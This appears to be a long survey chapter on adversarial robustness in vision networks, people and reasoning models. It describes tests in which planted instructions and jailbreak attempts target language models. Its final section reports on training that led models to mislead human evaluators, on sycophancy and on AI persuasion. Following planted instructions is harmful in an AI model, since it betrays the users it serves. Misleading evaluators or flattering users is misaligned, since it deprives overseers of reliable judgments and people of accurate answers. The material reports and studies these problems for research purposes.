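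## Time to think: recurrent processing and reasoning models, 2018 to 2026

Most of the networks in those experiments process a picture once, from first layer to last. The brain also sends signals from later visual areas back to earlier ones, and between neurons within an area, so its response to a picture develops over time. This recurrent processing might explain why people resist attacks that fool networks. On this hypothesis, the brain's first pass is about as easy to fool as a network, and later processing corrects its mistakes. A similar question is whether slower kinds of thought, such as the reasoning some language models write out before they answer, also help resist attacks.

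### Why a mask limits feedback

The first signals from a picture travel from the eye through the areas V1, V2 and V4 to IT, taking an estimated 10 to 15 milliseconds between stages. Feedback reaches an early area only after signals have travelled to a later area and back. If a masking pattern has replaced the picture by then, the early area is already responding to the mask, and the feedback no longer matches its activity. A brief exposure followed by a mask should therefore disrupt later processing more than the first pass, which is one reason Elsayed and colleagues used this method in 2018.

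Showing a picture briefly and then masking it is an imprecise way to block feedback. *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* notes that feedback between neighbouring areas can take as little as 10 milliseconds, so showing a picture for 63 milliseconds leaves time for some feedback. *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes* found that shorter viewing also cut short the first wave of activity, and that information about an object's category emerged later. Errors on brief, masked pictures may therefore come partly from a weaker first signal.

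### Pictures that the brain solves late

Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream's execution*, looked for pictures whose recognition depends on later processing. They tested people, two macaques and AlexNet, an eight-layer network without feedback, on 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object. The monkeys did much better than the network on 266 "challenge" pictures and about as well as the network on 149 control pictures.

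The researchers then recorded from 424 IT sites and calculated, for each 10-millisecond interval, how accurately a weighted sum of the activity could identify the object. The sum typically became as accurate as the monkeys after 115 milliseconds for control pictures and 145 for challenge pictures. IT neurons started responding to both kinds at the same time, so slow signals from the eye do not explain the delay. AlexNet's activity predicted 44% of the explainable variation in the early IT response but less than 20% in the later response. With a mask, the monkeys did worse on challenge pictures than on controls at short exposures, but not at 267 milliseconds.

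This is good evidence that later processing helps with difficult pictures, but nobody had designed these pictures to cause a particular error. Networks with more than 20 layers also recognized many of the challenge pictures and predicted the late activity better than AlexNet did. Recurrent processing may therefore have some of the same effects as extra layers, and extra layers do not stop attacks. ResNet-50, one of the deeper networks, fails on most pictures even under very weak attacks.

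### Recurrent networks under attack

Several groups have tested the hypothesis by building feedback into networks. In the design of Huang, Gornet and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback*, the network makes a first guess at the label and uses it to predict what the activity in an early layer should be. If h is that activity, g the prediction and η a step size, each round makes the change

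h ← h + η(g − h)

and then classifies the picture again. With adversarial training and a budget of 8 levels on CIFAR-10, this network got 48.9% of answers right under the strongest attack, compared with 42.3% for a similar network without feedback. Their accuracy on clean pictures was almost the same.

The advantage may be smaller than it looks. An attack that follows the gradient through every round uses more information than an attack on the first pass alone, so it should do at least as much damage. But when the network averaged its answers over the rounds, it got 55.0% correct under the full attack and 48.7% under the first-pass attack. Huang and colleagues attribute this to approximations in the gradient and the number of steps it passes through. As with other defences that hide the gradient, a better attack might find more errors. *Predify* (2021) also reports that feedback made networks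 harder to push towards a chosen wrong label.

Yang, Pang and Liu (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, studied networks that apply one layer repeatedly until its output stops changing. Ordinary training left these networks vulnerable to small changes in the input, although researchers had expected the stable final state to resist them. Adversarially trained versions resisted standard attacks better when stopped early than when run to the end. Yang and colleagues traced this partly to obscured gradients and built stronger attacks that used the intermediate steps. Under these attacks, the adversarially trained networks were about as robust as conventional ones of similar size, or somewhat more so.

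A simple loop shows why repetition alone does not remove an attack. Suppose that a unit starts at zero and repeatedly updates its activity z using the input x:

z ← a · z + x.

A perturbation δ in the input shifts the activity by δ after one round. If a lies between −1 and 1, the activity eventually settles, and the shift is then δ / (1 − a). With a = 0.5, settling doubles the shift. With a = −0.5, it reduces the shift by a third, but it also reduces the response to the genuine picture by the same proportion. To separate the perturbation from the picture, feedback has to bring in other information, such as what objects usually look like.

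### What remains of the hypothesis

Experiments on people count against the strongest version of this idea, that enough time removes the effect of an attack. Perturbations designed on robust models worked about equally well at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, and the small biases found in 2023 persisted with unlimited viewing. In the first experiment, however, no mask followed the pictures, so feedback could continue even after the shortest exposure. People might have made more errors if a mask had disrupted this later processing.

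Later processing helps when the first signal is weak or ambiguous, and it may still reduce the effect of attacks that exploit such signals. In a 2018 experiment, for example, pictures of other things altered towards "dog" reliably biased quick answers but not the slowest third of answers. Later processing is less likely to undo a perturbation that changes the features later stages rely on. Researchers could test this by showing the same people the same attacked pictures with and without a mask.

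### Second thoughts about headlines and sums

Given several seconds or minutes, people can also check a first impression against what they know. In 2020 Bence Bago, David Rand and Gordon Pennycook tested whether this helps with political news. They asked 1,635 people to judge true and false headlines quickly while remembering a pattern, then let them reconsider with no time limit. After reconsidering, participants believed false headlines less, while their belief in true ones did not fall. The extra thought did not make their judgments more partisan, which suggests that they did not mainly use it to defend their own side.

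In other tasks, deliberation changes less than people might expect. In a well-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the tempting answer is 10. In 2019 Bago and De Neys reported seven studies in which people answered such problems quickly and then again after thinking. Many of those who ended with the right answer had already given it under time pressure.

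People can also use reflection to justify an answer they did not give. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked 120 people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces and explain the choice. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed one, they explained the choice as if it were their own, sometimes citing details found only in the rejected face. Thinking about their reasons did not help them because they had already accepted the wrong photograph as their choice.

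### More computation for language models

Reasoning models are language models that write intermediate steps before answering. Developers can let them write more, which uses more computation without changing their weights. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether the extra computation makes attacks less effective. They used early reasoning models from OpenAI, mainly o1-preview and o1-mini, and gave them no adversarial training for the tasks tested.

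In one set of tests, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked block of text that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried, for example, to make it answer 42 or add one to the right answer. In other tests, the attacker hid instructions in a web page that the model had to read. On many of these tasks, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the model did more reasoning. When 40 people tried to make o1-preview break its content rules, they needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest reasoning level and 22.6 at the highest.

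More reasoning did not reliably help when the rules were ambiguous, since an attacker could reword a harmful request until answering it no longer clearly broke the rules. Some attacks also succeeded more often as reasoning first increased, because the model needed a little reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions. At most settings, the longest 5% of reasoning runs were more vulnerable than runs of typical length. The model may have been stuck in an unproductive loop in these runs, or the cases that take longest may be the hardest to get right.

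### When the reasoning is visible

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated such tests on 12 open models, with reasoning limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words). When they scored only the final answer, more reasoning usually helped. QwQ-32B ignored planted instructions about 35% of the time at the lowest limit and 75% at the highest. As in the earlier study, more reasoning helped little against openly harmful requests.

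The result reversed when they scored the reasoning itself. One model's success against planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as the limit rose. Longer reasoning gives more opportunities for something harmful to appear. If every token carries a risk of at least p, the chance that at least one harmful token appears among L tokens is at least

1 − (1 − p)ᴸ.

If each token carries a one in 10,000 risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. The reversal therefore comes from a change in what counts as a failure, and does not mean the final answers got worse. Its importance depends on what the attacker wants. A secret that appears in visible reasoning has already leaked, but a planted instruction may do no harm if the model considers it and then ignores it. Hiding the reasoning does not fully protect against attacks, because some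 models can use outside tools before they give a final answer.

### Reasoning from a corrupted picture

Extra reasoning helped o1 less with altered pictures. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacks designed on other models still fooled it 39% of the time at the highest reasoning level shown, compared with 46% at the lowest. The paper proposes that extra computation helps more when the attacked input resembles the model's training data. If so, adversarial training should increase the benefit of reasoning as well as make the model more robust from the start.

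Three related vision-language models classified 200 pictures, each with changes of at most 16 levels. The models chose from 30 labels, either directly or after writing out their reasoning.

| Adversarial training | Attacked pictures: direct answer | Attacked pictures: with reasoning | Clean pictures: direct answer | Clean pictures: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 44.5% | 69.5% | 82.0% |
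| Light | 56.0% | 65.5% | 61.5% | 71.0% |
| Extensive | 62.0% | 73.0% | 62.0% | 72.5% |

On attacked pictures, only the two adversarially trained models had gains that were statistically significant by the researchers' standard. But the three models gained 6.5, 9.5 and 11 points, and with so few pictures the differences between these gains could easily be due to chance. A comparison within one larger reasoning model is more convincing. Letting it write thousands of tokens significantly improved its accuracy on attacked pictures only after the researchers had made its visual component robust.

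Their example is a picture of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. The robust version mentioned the snout 28 times in its reasoning. The original mentioned it four times, concluded that it was absent and gave the wrong answer. Its reasoning relied on the output of its visual component, which the attack had already corrupted.

### Results from 2026

Later studies have found that written reasoning does not always influence the decision it appears to explain. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) studied how four open models decide whether to refuse a request. A simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity at the first token of its reasoning predicted the final decision with up to 88% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

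That alone does not show that the reasoning was useless, because many requests are easy to judge. Ri and colleagues therefore cut the reasoning short at different points and generated eight final answers from each. If a share q of these answers were refusals, they measured the remaining uncertainty as

4q(1 − q),

which is 1 when the answers split evenly and 0 when they all agree. The average was below 0.2 after only a fifth of the reasoning. For comparison, it would be 0.19 if 95% of the answers from every starting point agreed. When the text did switch between favouring refusal and favouring compliance, 71% to 92% of the switches had no statistically reliable effect on the outcome. Reasoning did not make any of the models better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. These were fairly small models, so larger ones may differ.

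Other results are mixed. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, challenged nine leading reasoning models over several turns of conversation. Most did better than models without reasoning, but misleading suggestions worked on all nine. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) found that attacks reduced safety 20% to 45% more in models with a thinking mode, and suggested that each reasoning step gives an attacker another chance to persuade the model. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), the attacker had planted false ideas during training. Moderately longer reasoning partly corrected them, but even longer reasoning brought them back.

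Some newer reasoning models replace written reasoning steps with a few internal states to save computation. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that this can remove chances to reconsider an early mistake.

### What extra time can check

Extra time helps most when a person or model can check the misleading input against something the attacker does not control. A reader can check a false headline against what they already know. A language model told to ignore a block of text can work through the original mathematics problem again. The people who defended a choice they had not made had no such information, and neither did the model that reasoned about a weevil after failing to detect its snout.

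Suppose that an attack corrupts the input in 10% of cases, and every check then gives the same wrong answer. In the other 90%, each check is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the rest. One check gives an error rate of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 28%. A majority vote of three checks lowers it to about 19%, and a vote of 21 to about 10%. More checks cannot lower it below 10%, because they all start from the same corrupted input. Someone judging the Müller-Lyer figure by eye has a similar problem, since each look starts from the same misleading image, but a ruler gives them an independent measurement.

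An attacker can also reduce the time available for checking. The swindlers in Stajano and Wilson's study forced decisions within minutes, and Zaremba and colleagues found that some inputs made o1-mini reason less and become easier to mislead. They point out that developers can monitor for unusually short reasoning, which may make this kind of attack easier to detect.

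## Who decides the right answer, and how to compare people and machines fairly

Anyone can check the line lengths in the Müller-Lyer figure with a ruler, but most tests of image networks have no comparable independent measurement. The right answer for a picture in CIFAR-10 or ImageNet is the label that people gave it before anyone altered it. Researchers who alter the picture to fool a network keep that label because they assume that a small enough change cannot turn a horse into a dog. If that assumption fails, they mark the network wrong for giving the answer that most people would now give.

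### Attacked pictures that no longer fit their labels

Brian Bartoldson and three colleagues tested this assumption in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They first asked how far adversarial training could go. They trained networks of many sizes on up to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 pictures, then fitted a formula that predicts the loss on attacked pictures from the number of weights N and the number of training pictures D. For training pictures of perfect quality, it is

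L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48.

The first two terms shrink as networks and training sets grow, but the last one stays. A second fitted line converts the loss into accuracy:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L.

With 316 million weights and 100 million pictures, the predicted loss is about 0.68 and the predicted accuracy about 74%. With unlimited amounts of both, the predicted loss falls to 0.48 and the accuracy rises only to 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching people would take about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. Their best network set a record accuracy of 73.71% that year, with changes of up to 8 levels.

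Three members of the team then labelled the 2,629 attacked pictures, out of 10,000, that had fooled this network. They got about 64% right on average. Assuming they would have named all the other pictures correctly, human accuracy on the whole test is 90.46%, close to the predicted limit. The team classed 727 pictures, or 7.3% of the test, as invalid because too few raters could find the labelled object. For 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. Leaving out all the invalid pictures raises the network's score to 79.49%.

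The match at 90% is less impressive than it looks. Another formula, fitted to the same kind of data, has a last term of 0.52, which would put the limit at about 87%. The raters also mislabelled more than a tenth of the same 2,629 pictures before the attack, so some of their errors had nothing to do with it. Those errors probably arose because CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide. Even so, a network that labelled pictures exactly as people do would lose several points on this test.

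### Keeping an answer that has become wrong

A network can also fail by changing its answer too little. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define this failure for a picture x, a network f, the human label O and a budget ε. The attacker looks for an altered picture x* with

f(x*) = f(x), O(x*) ≠ O(x) and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε.

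In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but the network still classifies it as a 3. The Moses question relies on a similar weakness in readers.

To make such pictures automatically, the researchers took a digit, found the example of a different digit that most resembled it after small shifts and rotations, and used that example as a guide for altering the first. They also altered some digits by hand. An attack counted as a success only if at least 70% of the human raters agreed on a new label.

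| Largest change to any pixel (share of the brightness range) | Digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 30%, automatic | 21% |
| 30%, by hand | 26% |
| 40%, automatic | 37% |
| 40%, by hand | 88% |

One network was mathematically guaranteed to keep the original label on 87% of the test digits after any change of up to 40%. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The guarantee held, but many of those digits had become other digits, so the original label was no longer correct. Jacobsen (2019) had already reported in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that networks trained to resist small changes are more prone to this failure than undefended ones.

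A change of 40% of the pixel range is large compared with the usual limit on CIFAR-10, which is 8 levels, or 3%. But a change within the L2 budgets used to fool people can also replace the object in a photograph. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple using a change of L2 length 19. Gaziv and colleagues allowed lengths up to 30 when they made people name the wrong animal.

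A better measure of distance would be hard to find. If a measure always put a picture closer to every picture with the same label than to any picture with a different one, anyone could label a new picture correctly by copying the label of the nearest labelled picture. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

### Whether the person is wrong or the picture has changed

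The original label records what the picture showed before it was changed, so it is a reasonable standard after a change of 2 levels but a doubtful one after a change of length 30.

The 2018 experiment treated the judgments of unhurried viewers as the right answers, so it could not detect those viewers' own errors. Deciding the right answer by a 70% vote has the same limit. If enough viewers think that one of the two equal lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion is longer, the vote counts that answer as correct.

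The object in front of the camera is a better standard, particularly when the attacker alters the object and leaves the image file alone. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner describes stickers that made a recognition system read a stop sign as a yield sign, and patterned glasses that made face-recognition software identify a man as the actress Milla Jovovich 87% of the time. Drivers still have to stop at the sign, and the glasses don't change who the man is. The standard is harder to apply when the attacker alters the file. If someone painted a dog over a cat completely, the file would show a dog even though the camera had been pointing at a cat.

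Measurement does not depend on how a picture looks to anyone, but it can settle only narrow questions. With a light meter, we can confirm that two squares in the checker shadow illusion are equally bright on the page, but not whether a computer-made image depicts a cat. Buckner gives the example of a photograph of a dress that looked blue to some people and gold to others. We can check the colour of the real dress, but there may be no right answer for an artificial version of the picture.

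Gaziv and colleagues therefore showed that an attacker can steer people who are not rushed to a chosen answer, but they did not always establish that this answer was wrong.

### Patterns that may be real

Buckner also asks whether some features that networks use but people cannot see might be worth keeping. Networks predict how proteins fold better than earlier methods did, and he speculates that they rely on patterns spread along the whole protein that no person could take in. A pattern can be real even if people cannot see it, just as many birds see colour differences in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us.

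But a useful feature may not be real. A lens flare in a photograph helps locate the sun, although the camera created it. Buckner calls such features artifacts and suggests two ways to detect them. One is to check whether very different methods find the same feature. The features that Ilyas and colleagues studied do appear in many networks, but these networks are trained similarly, so the agreement is weak evidence that the features are real. The other is to intervene on the feature. If changing a pattern in a protein changes how the protein folds in the predicted way, the pattern is probably not an artifact.

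The network's answer to an attacked photograph is wrong under either test. Suppose a certain fine texture does tend to accompany cats. An attacker who adds it to a photograph of a dog has planted false evidence, and a network that answers "cat" is still wrong about the animal. Buckner's argument matters more for deciding whether engineers should remove such features, because removing them might discard real information.

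### Giving both sides the same test

Psychologists who study infants and animals have long had to distinguish what a creature knows from what it shows. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies this distinction to machines. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, so their clumsiness had hidden what they knew. A fairer test can also confirm that a difference is real. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English, so researchers tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee, and he still failed to learn the grammar.

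Firestone proposes giving machines human limits, giving people the limits of machines, and adapting the task to each where neither is possible. Eyesight is one human limit. Some perturbations are too small to change what an ordinary screen displays, so a person who "resists" them has seen only the original picture. A 2018 experiment by Elsayed and colleagues used a simulated retina, which Firestone credits with producing attacks that also worked on people. But those attacks also had to fool ten networks at once, so the retina may be only part of the reason they worked.

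The answers people can choose from can change a result just as much, as the dispute over "deciphering" machine errors showed. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, changed pictures heavily in ways that left a network's label correct. Five people then labelled the pictures, with "cannot tell" as an extra option. At the two highest levels of change, they gave about 3 right answers in 35 and chose "cannot tell" about 28 times. If they had guessed among the ten labels on those 28 trials, they would have scored about 6 out of 35, and no one could have seen from the score that they recognized nothing. Random noise of the same magnitude reduced their accuracy about as much, so this small study shows only that the network kept its answer on pictures people could not read.

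In a fair comparison, the attacker should also know as much about the people as about the machine. Bartoldson and colleagues gave GPT-4 the 2,629 pictures that had fooled their record-holding network, and it named 44% of them correctly. Counted in the same way as the human score, that comes to 85.31% on the whole test, well above the network's 73.71%. GPT-4 scored higher because the attacker had designed the pictures to fool the other network, not because it was more robust. The human score of 90.46% has the same advantage.

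Lapses of attention can bias a comparison in either direction. A person who recognizes every picture but guesses among ten labels on a tenth of the trials scores 91% and looks slightly vulnerable. When people are asked whether they notice an alteration, careless raters make the attack look better hidden than it is. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, therefore screened participants for colour blindness, tested whether they understood the task and excluded those who failed at least two of six attention checks. Their study of 346 people covered six attacks that alter colours or use image generators, and participants noticed the changes made by all six. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that people also get tired and cannot set aside what they already know, whereas an algorithm can repeat a task indefinitely.

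The result also depends on whether a machine is compared with one person or with a group. Suppose that each of eleven viewers names unclear pictures correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. Their majority vote would be right almost 99% of the time, so a network that scores 90% would be more accurate than any single viewer but less accurate than the group.

### Equal scores and different methods

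Even a fair test may not show how either side reached its answers. Wichmann and Geirhos recommend checking whether people and networks make mistakes on the same pictures. Chance produces a good deal of agreement here. If two observers are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be right or both wrong on

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

of the pictures. Only agreement beyond that suggests that they find the same pictures difficult.

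Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, give an example of networks succeeding at a task by different means from people. They trained a ResNet-50 to tell whether a picture contained a closed outline among scattered lines. It was right 99.95% of the time, and people were right 88% of the time. This score did not show that the network had learned what "closed" means, because its accuracy fell almost to chance when the lines changed colour. People given white lines instead of black still scored about 90%. A second network, BagNet-33, uses only features that fit inside a patch of 33 by 33 pixels, which is too small to contain a whole outline. It still scored close to 90%, mostly by detecting the loose end of a short line.

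Their five checks are to isolate the property under study, match the conditions, distinguish a mechanism that is sufficient from one that is necessary, test whether the result holds elsewhere, and avoid assuming that machines work as people do. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner warns of a related bias, in which critics often compare machines with an inflated idea of what people can do.

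The third check overturned one of Firestone's own examples. In 2018 Kim, Ricci and Serre trained nine networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, and all nine did little better than guessing. Firestone considered whether limits of eyesight, the choice of answers or a mismatch between tasks could explain the failure. He found that none did, and concluded that the difference between people and networks was probably fundamental. But the networks had at most six layers. Funke and colleagues trained a larger network, ResNet-50, on 28,000 pictures per problem, compared with a million in the earlier study, and it solved all the same-different problems in the test set. It had already been trained on ImageNet, much as people already have years of visual experience. ResNet-50 has no feedback connections, so these were evidently not necessary, although the earlier researchers had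 thought them important.

### Scoring consistency

An average can also hide failures that matter to someone who relies on a system every day. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in groups of four closely related ones. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and related questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all the models' wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

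Occasional slips might explain much of that drop. If each answer is right 97% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that four in a row are right is

0.97⁴ ≈ 89%.

A person who got 3% of easy questions wrong would also score 89% under this rule, so a comparison is fair only if it applies the same rule to people. Testing consistency on a fixed set of questions is still milder than an attack, because an attacker searches for a version that fails.

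The choice of questions also favours people. Kelly and colleagues wanted questions that are simple for a person and that it would be surprising for a leading model to get wrong. A test built from questions that models answer easily and people get wrong would make people look unreliable.

### One comparison, scored twice

An experiment on cropped photographs shows how much this kind of selection can matter. In 2016 the vision scientist Shimon Ullman and colleagues (not the Ullman who wrote *The Illusion-Illusion*) repeatedly cropped or blurred pictures until most people could no longer name the object. Recognition dropped suddenly at the final step, and the size of that drop is called the "recognition gap". If 90% of people recognize one crop and only 20% recognize a slightly smaller one, the gap is 0.7. The average gap was 0.71 for people and 0.14 for machines shown the same crops. Ullman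 and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features and processes that the machines lacked.

People's answers had determined where the cropping stopped, however. Funke and colleagues repeated the search with BagNet-33 choosing its own crops.

| Who chose the crops | Gap for people | Gap for machines |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| A machine | Low, in a separate study | 0.99 |

People and machines each have a sharp recognition limit on image crops chosen for them and a much weaker one on crops chosen for the other. The supposed difference in kind disappears, although they still depend on different fragments of a picture. People have a similar advantage on pictures made to fool a network.

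The second scoring is still not quite fair. The human gap is a difference between the shares of people who recognized the object. People stop recognizing it at slightly different sizes, which makes the average drop more gradual. The machine's gap comes from a single network's confidence. Testing one person many times, or a varied group of networks, would show how much of the remaining difference between 0.71 and 0.99 is real.

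## Whether AI could find inputs that mislead human evaluators

When people mislabel pictures for a test, the scores become a little less exact. Mistakes matter more when developers train an AI system on people's judgments, because training then favours the outputs people approve of, even by mistake. For a human evaluator, someone whose judgment developers use to train or check a system, an adversarial example would be an output that wins approval although it is wrong or harmful. Training could produce one without anyone intending it.

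Most chatbots go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Evaluators rate a model's answers or choose between pairs of them. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgments, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly. This resembles a transfer attack, with the reward model as a substitute for the human evaluators. Developers usually also penalize the chatbot for drifting far from its original behaviour, which is loosely similar to a perturbation budget.

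### Early warnings

In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (December 2018), the AI safety writer Wei Dai applied the idea of adversarial examples to human values. Dai saw no reason to expect people's sense of what is good to handle such examples, or unfamiliar inputs, better than machine learning systems do. Dai therefore thought that even an AI that was trying to help might corrupt its users' values by accident. Dai argued by analogy and offered no experiments.

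Two months later, Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, warned that advanced systems might give plausible-sounding answers that are wrong in ways people would not notice. A system could do this without intending to deceive, since one trained on human judgments may have no notion of truth apart from the answers people call best. The severity of the problem depends on human psychology, so they called for experiments on the evaluators.

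Paul Christiano, who had led early work on training from human preferences, raised a related concern the same year in his essay *What failure looks like*. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites the essay for the irony that a method meant to control AI might leave people wrongly believing they are in control.

### How selection for approval rewards error

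A simple model shows how much of an apparent improvement can be error. Suppose that an output has quality V and that the evaluator misjudges it by X, so that its approval is

U = V + X.

Suppose quality V and error X are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Approval, their sum, then has a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so picking the most approved of 100 outputs raises approval by 2.51 × √2, or about 3.5 units. Quality and error have the same spread, so each accounts for half of the rise, about 1.8 units. The chosen output is better, but its approval rises twice as much as its quality. Picking from a million outputs would raise quality by 3.4 units, so stronger selection still helps.

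That changes if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are more common than a bell curve allows. Suppose the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x³ for every x above 1. These errors have a standard deviation of about 0.9, slightly less than before. Among a million outputs, however, the largest error is typically around 100 units, while the highest quality is only about 5 units above average. The output with the highest approval is almost always the one with the largest error, and its expected quality is only about 0.04 units above average.

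Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in general that if quality and error are independent and the error has a sufficiently heavier tail, selecting for ever higher approval eventually yields no gain in quality. If the error's tail is as light as a bell curve's and quality has no upper limit, the gain in quality is also unlimited. They also show that the usual penalty for drifting from the original model does not rule out the first outcome.

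Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. A direct search for high-scoring text in one of them found no extreme scores. These results are mildly reassuring about those models, but they do not measure human evaluators' errors. Random sampling can also miss rare errors, just as it misses adversarial pictures. Kwa and colleagues add that quality and error are probably not independent in practice.

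### Evaluators after training on approval

Wen and colleagues tested human evaluators on tasks with known right answers, so they could measure approval and correctness separately. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could also run. Both groups judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which, and they earned more for correct judgments.

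For the passages, the researchers used two reward models. They trained one on people's untimed judgments of similar arguments and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users. For the programs, they used an automatic score that agreed with human judgments almost as well as people agreed with one another.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
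|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, automatic score | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after the training, depending on the case, so a few gullible people do not explain the result. Carelessness does not explain it either, since evaluators spent at least as long on the outputs produced after training. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actual correctness, the models improved at the tasks, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

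The evaluators had very little time, however. The average passage was about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,800 words, which would take most adults about 15 minutes to read. The evaluators were closer to the time-limited observers in the image experiments than to careful reviewers, and their error rate was already above 40% before the training. The experiment shows that ordinary training can steer hurried evaluators towards approving wrong answers. Wen and colleagues leave open how more capable evaluators would do.

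### Sycophancy

A simpler way to win approval is to agree with people. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it flatters users or confirms their beliefs at the expense of accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) tested the reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 on replies to people with mistaken beliefs. Sycophantic replies scored higher than basic truthful ones 95% of the time. More helpful truthful replies usually beat sycophantic ones, but they lost 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Human raters also chose the helpful truthful reply less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

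Later work suggests that the pressure towards flattery exists but is uneven. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three large collections of human preferences. Preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The paper also cites an analysis of four datasets in which preferred replies were only slightly more sycophantic.

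Small margins can still matter when training amplifies them. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

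Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the standard tests looked good and the users who tried it liked it, so OpenAI released the update. It began withdrawing it three days later. The trial with users was a poor check because it measured approval, which the training had just increased. The update combined several changes, so the case does not show how much the ratings alone contributed. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before a release and give more weight to testers' doubts.

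### Experiments on persuasion

An AI that can persuade people could also persuade an evaluator to abandon a correct judgment. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate a social or political question for about ten minutes with either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent agreed with it more after the debate were 81% higher than in debates between two people. Without that information, GPT-4 was not clearly more persuasive than people were.

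The paper first reported that the personal information gave GPT-4 a significant advantage. In *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi and colleagues withdrew that conclusion after finding a calculation error. The difference between GPT-4 with and without the information could be due to chance (P = 0.07).

A much larger study also found that personal information made little difference. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. On a 100-point scale of agreement, personal information added less than half a point on average. Training mattered more, with two versions of GPT-4o differing by 3.5 points.

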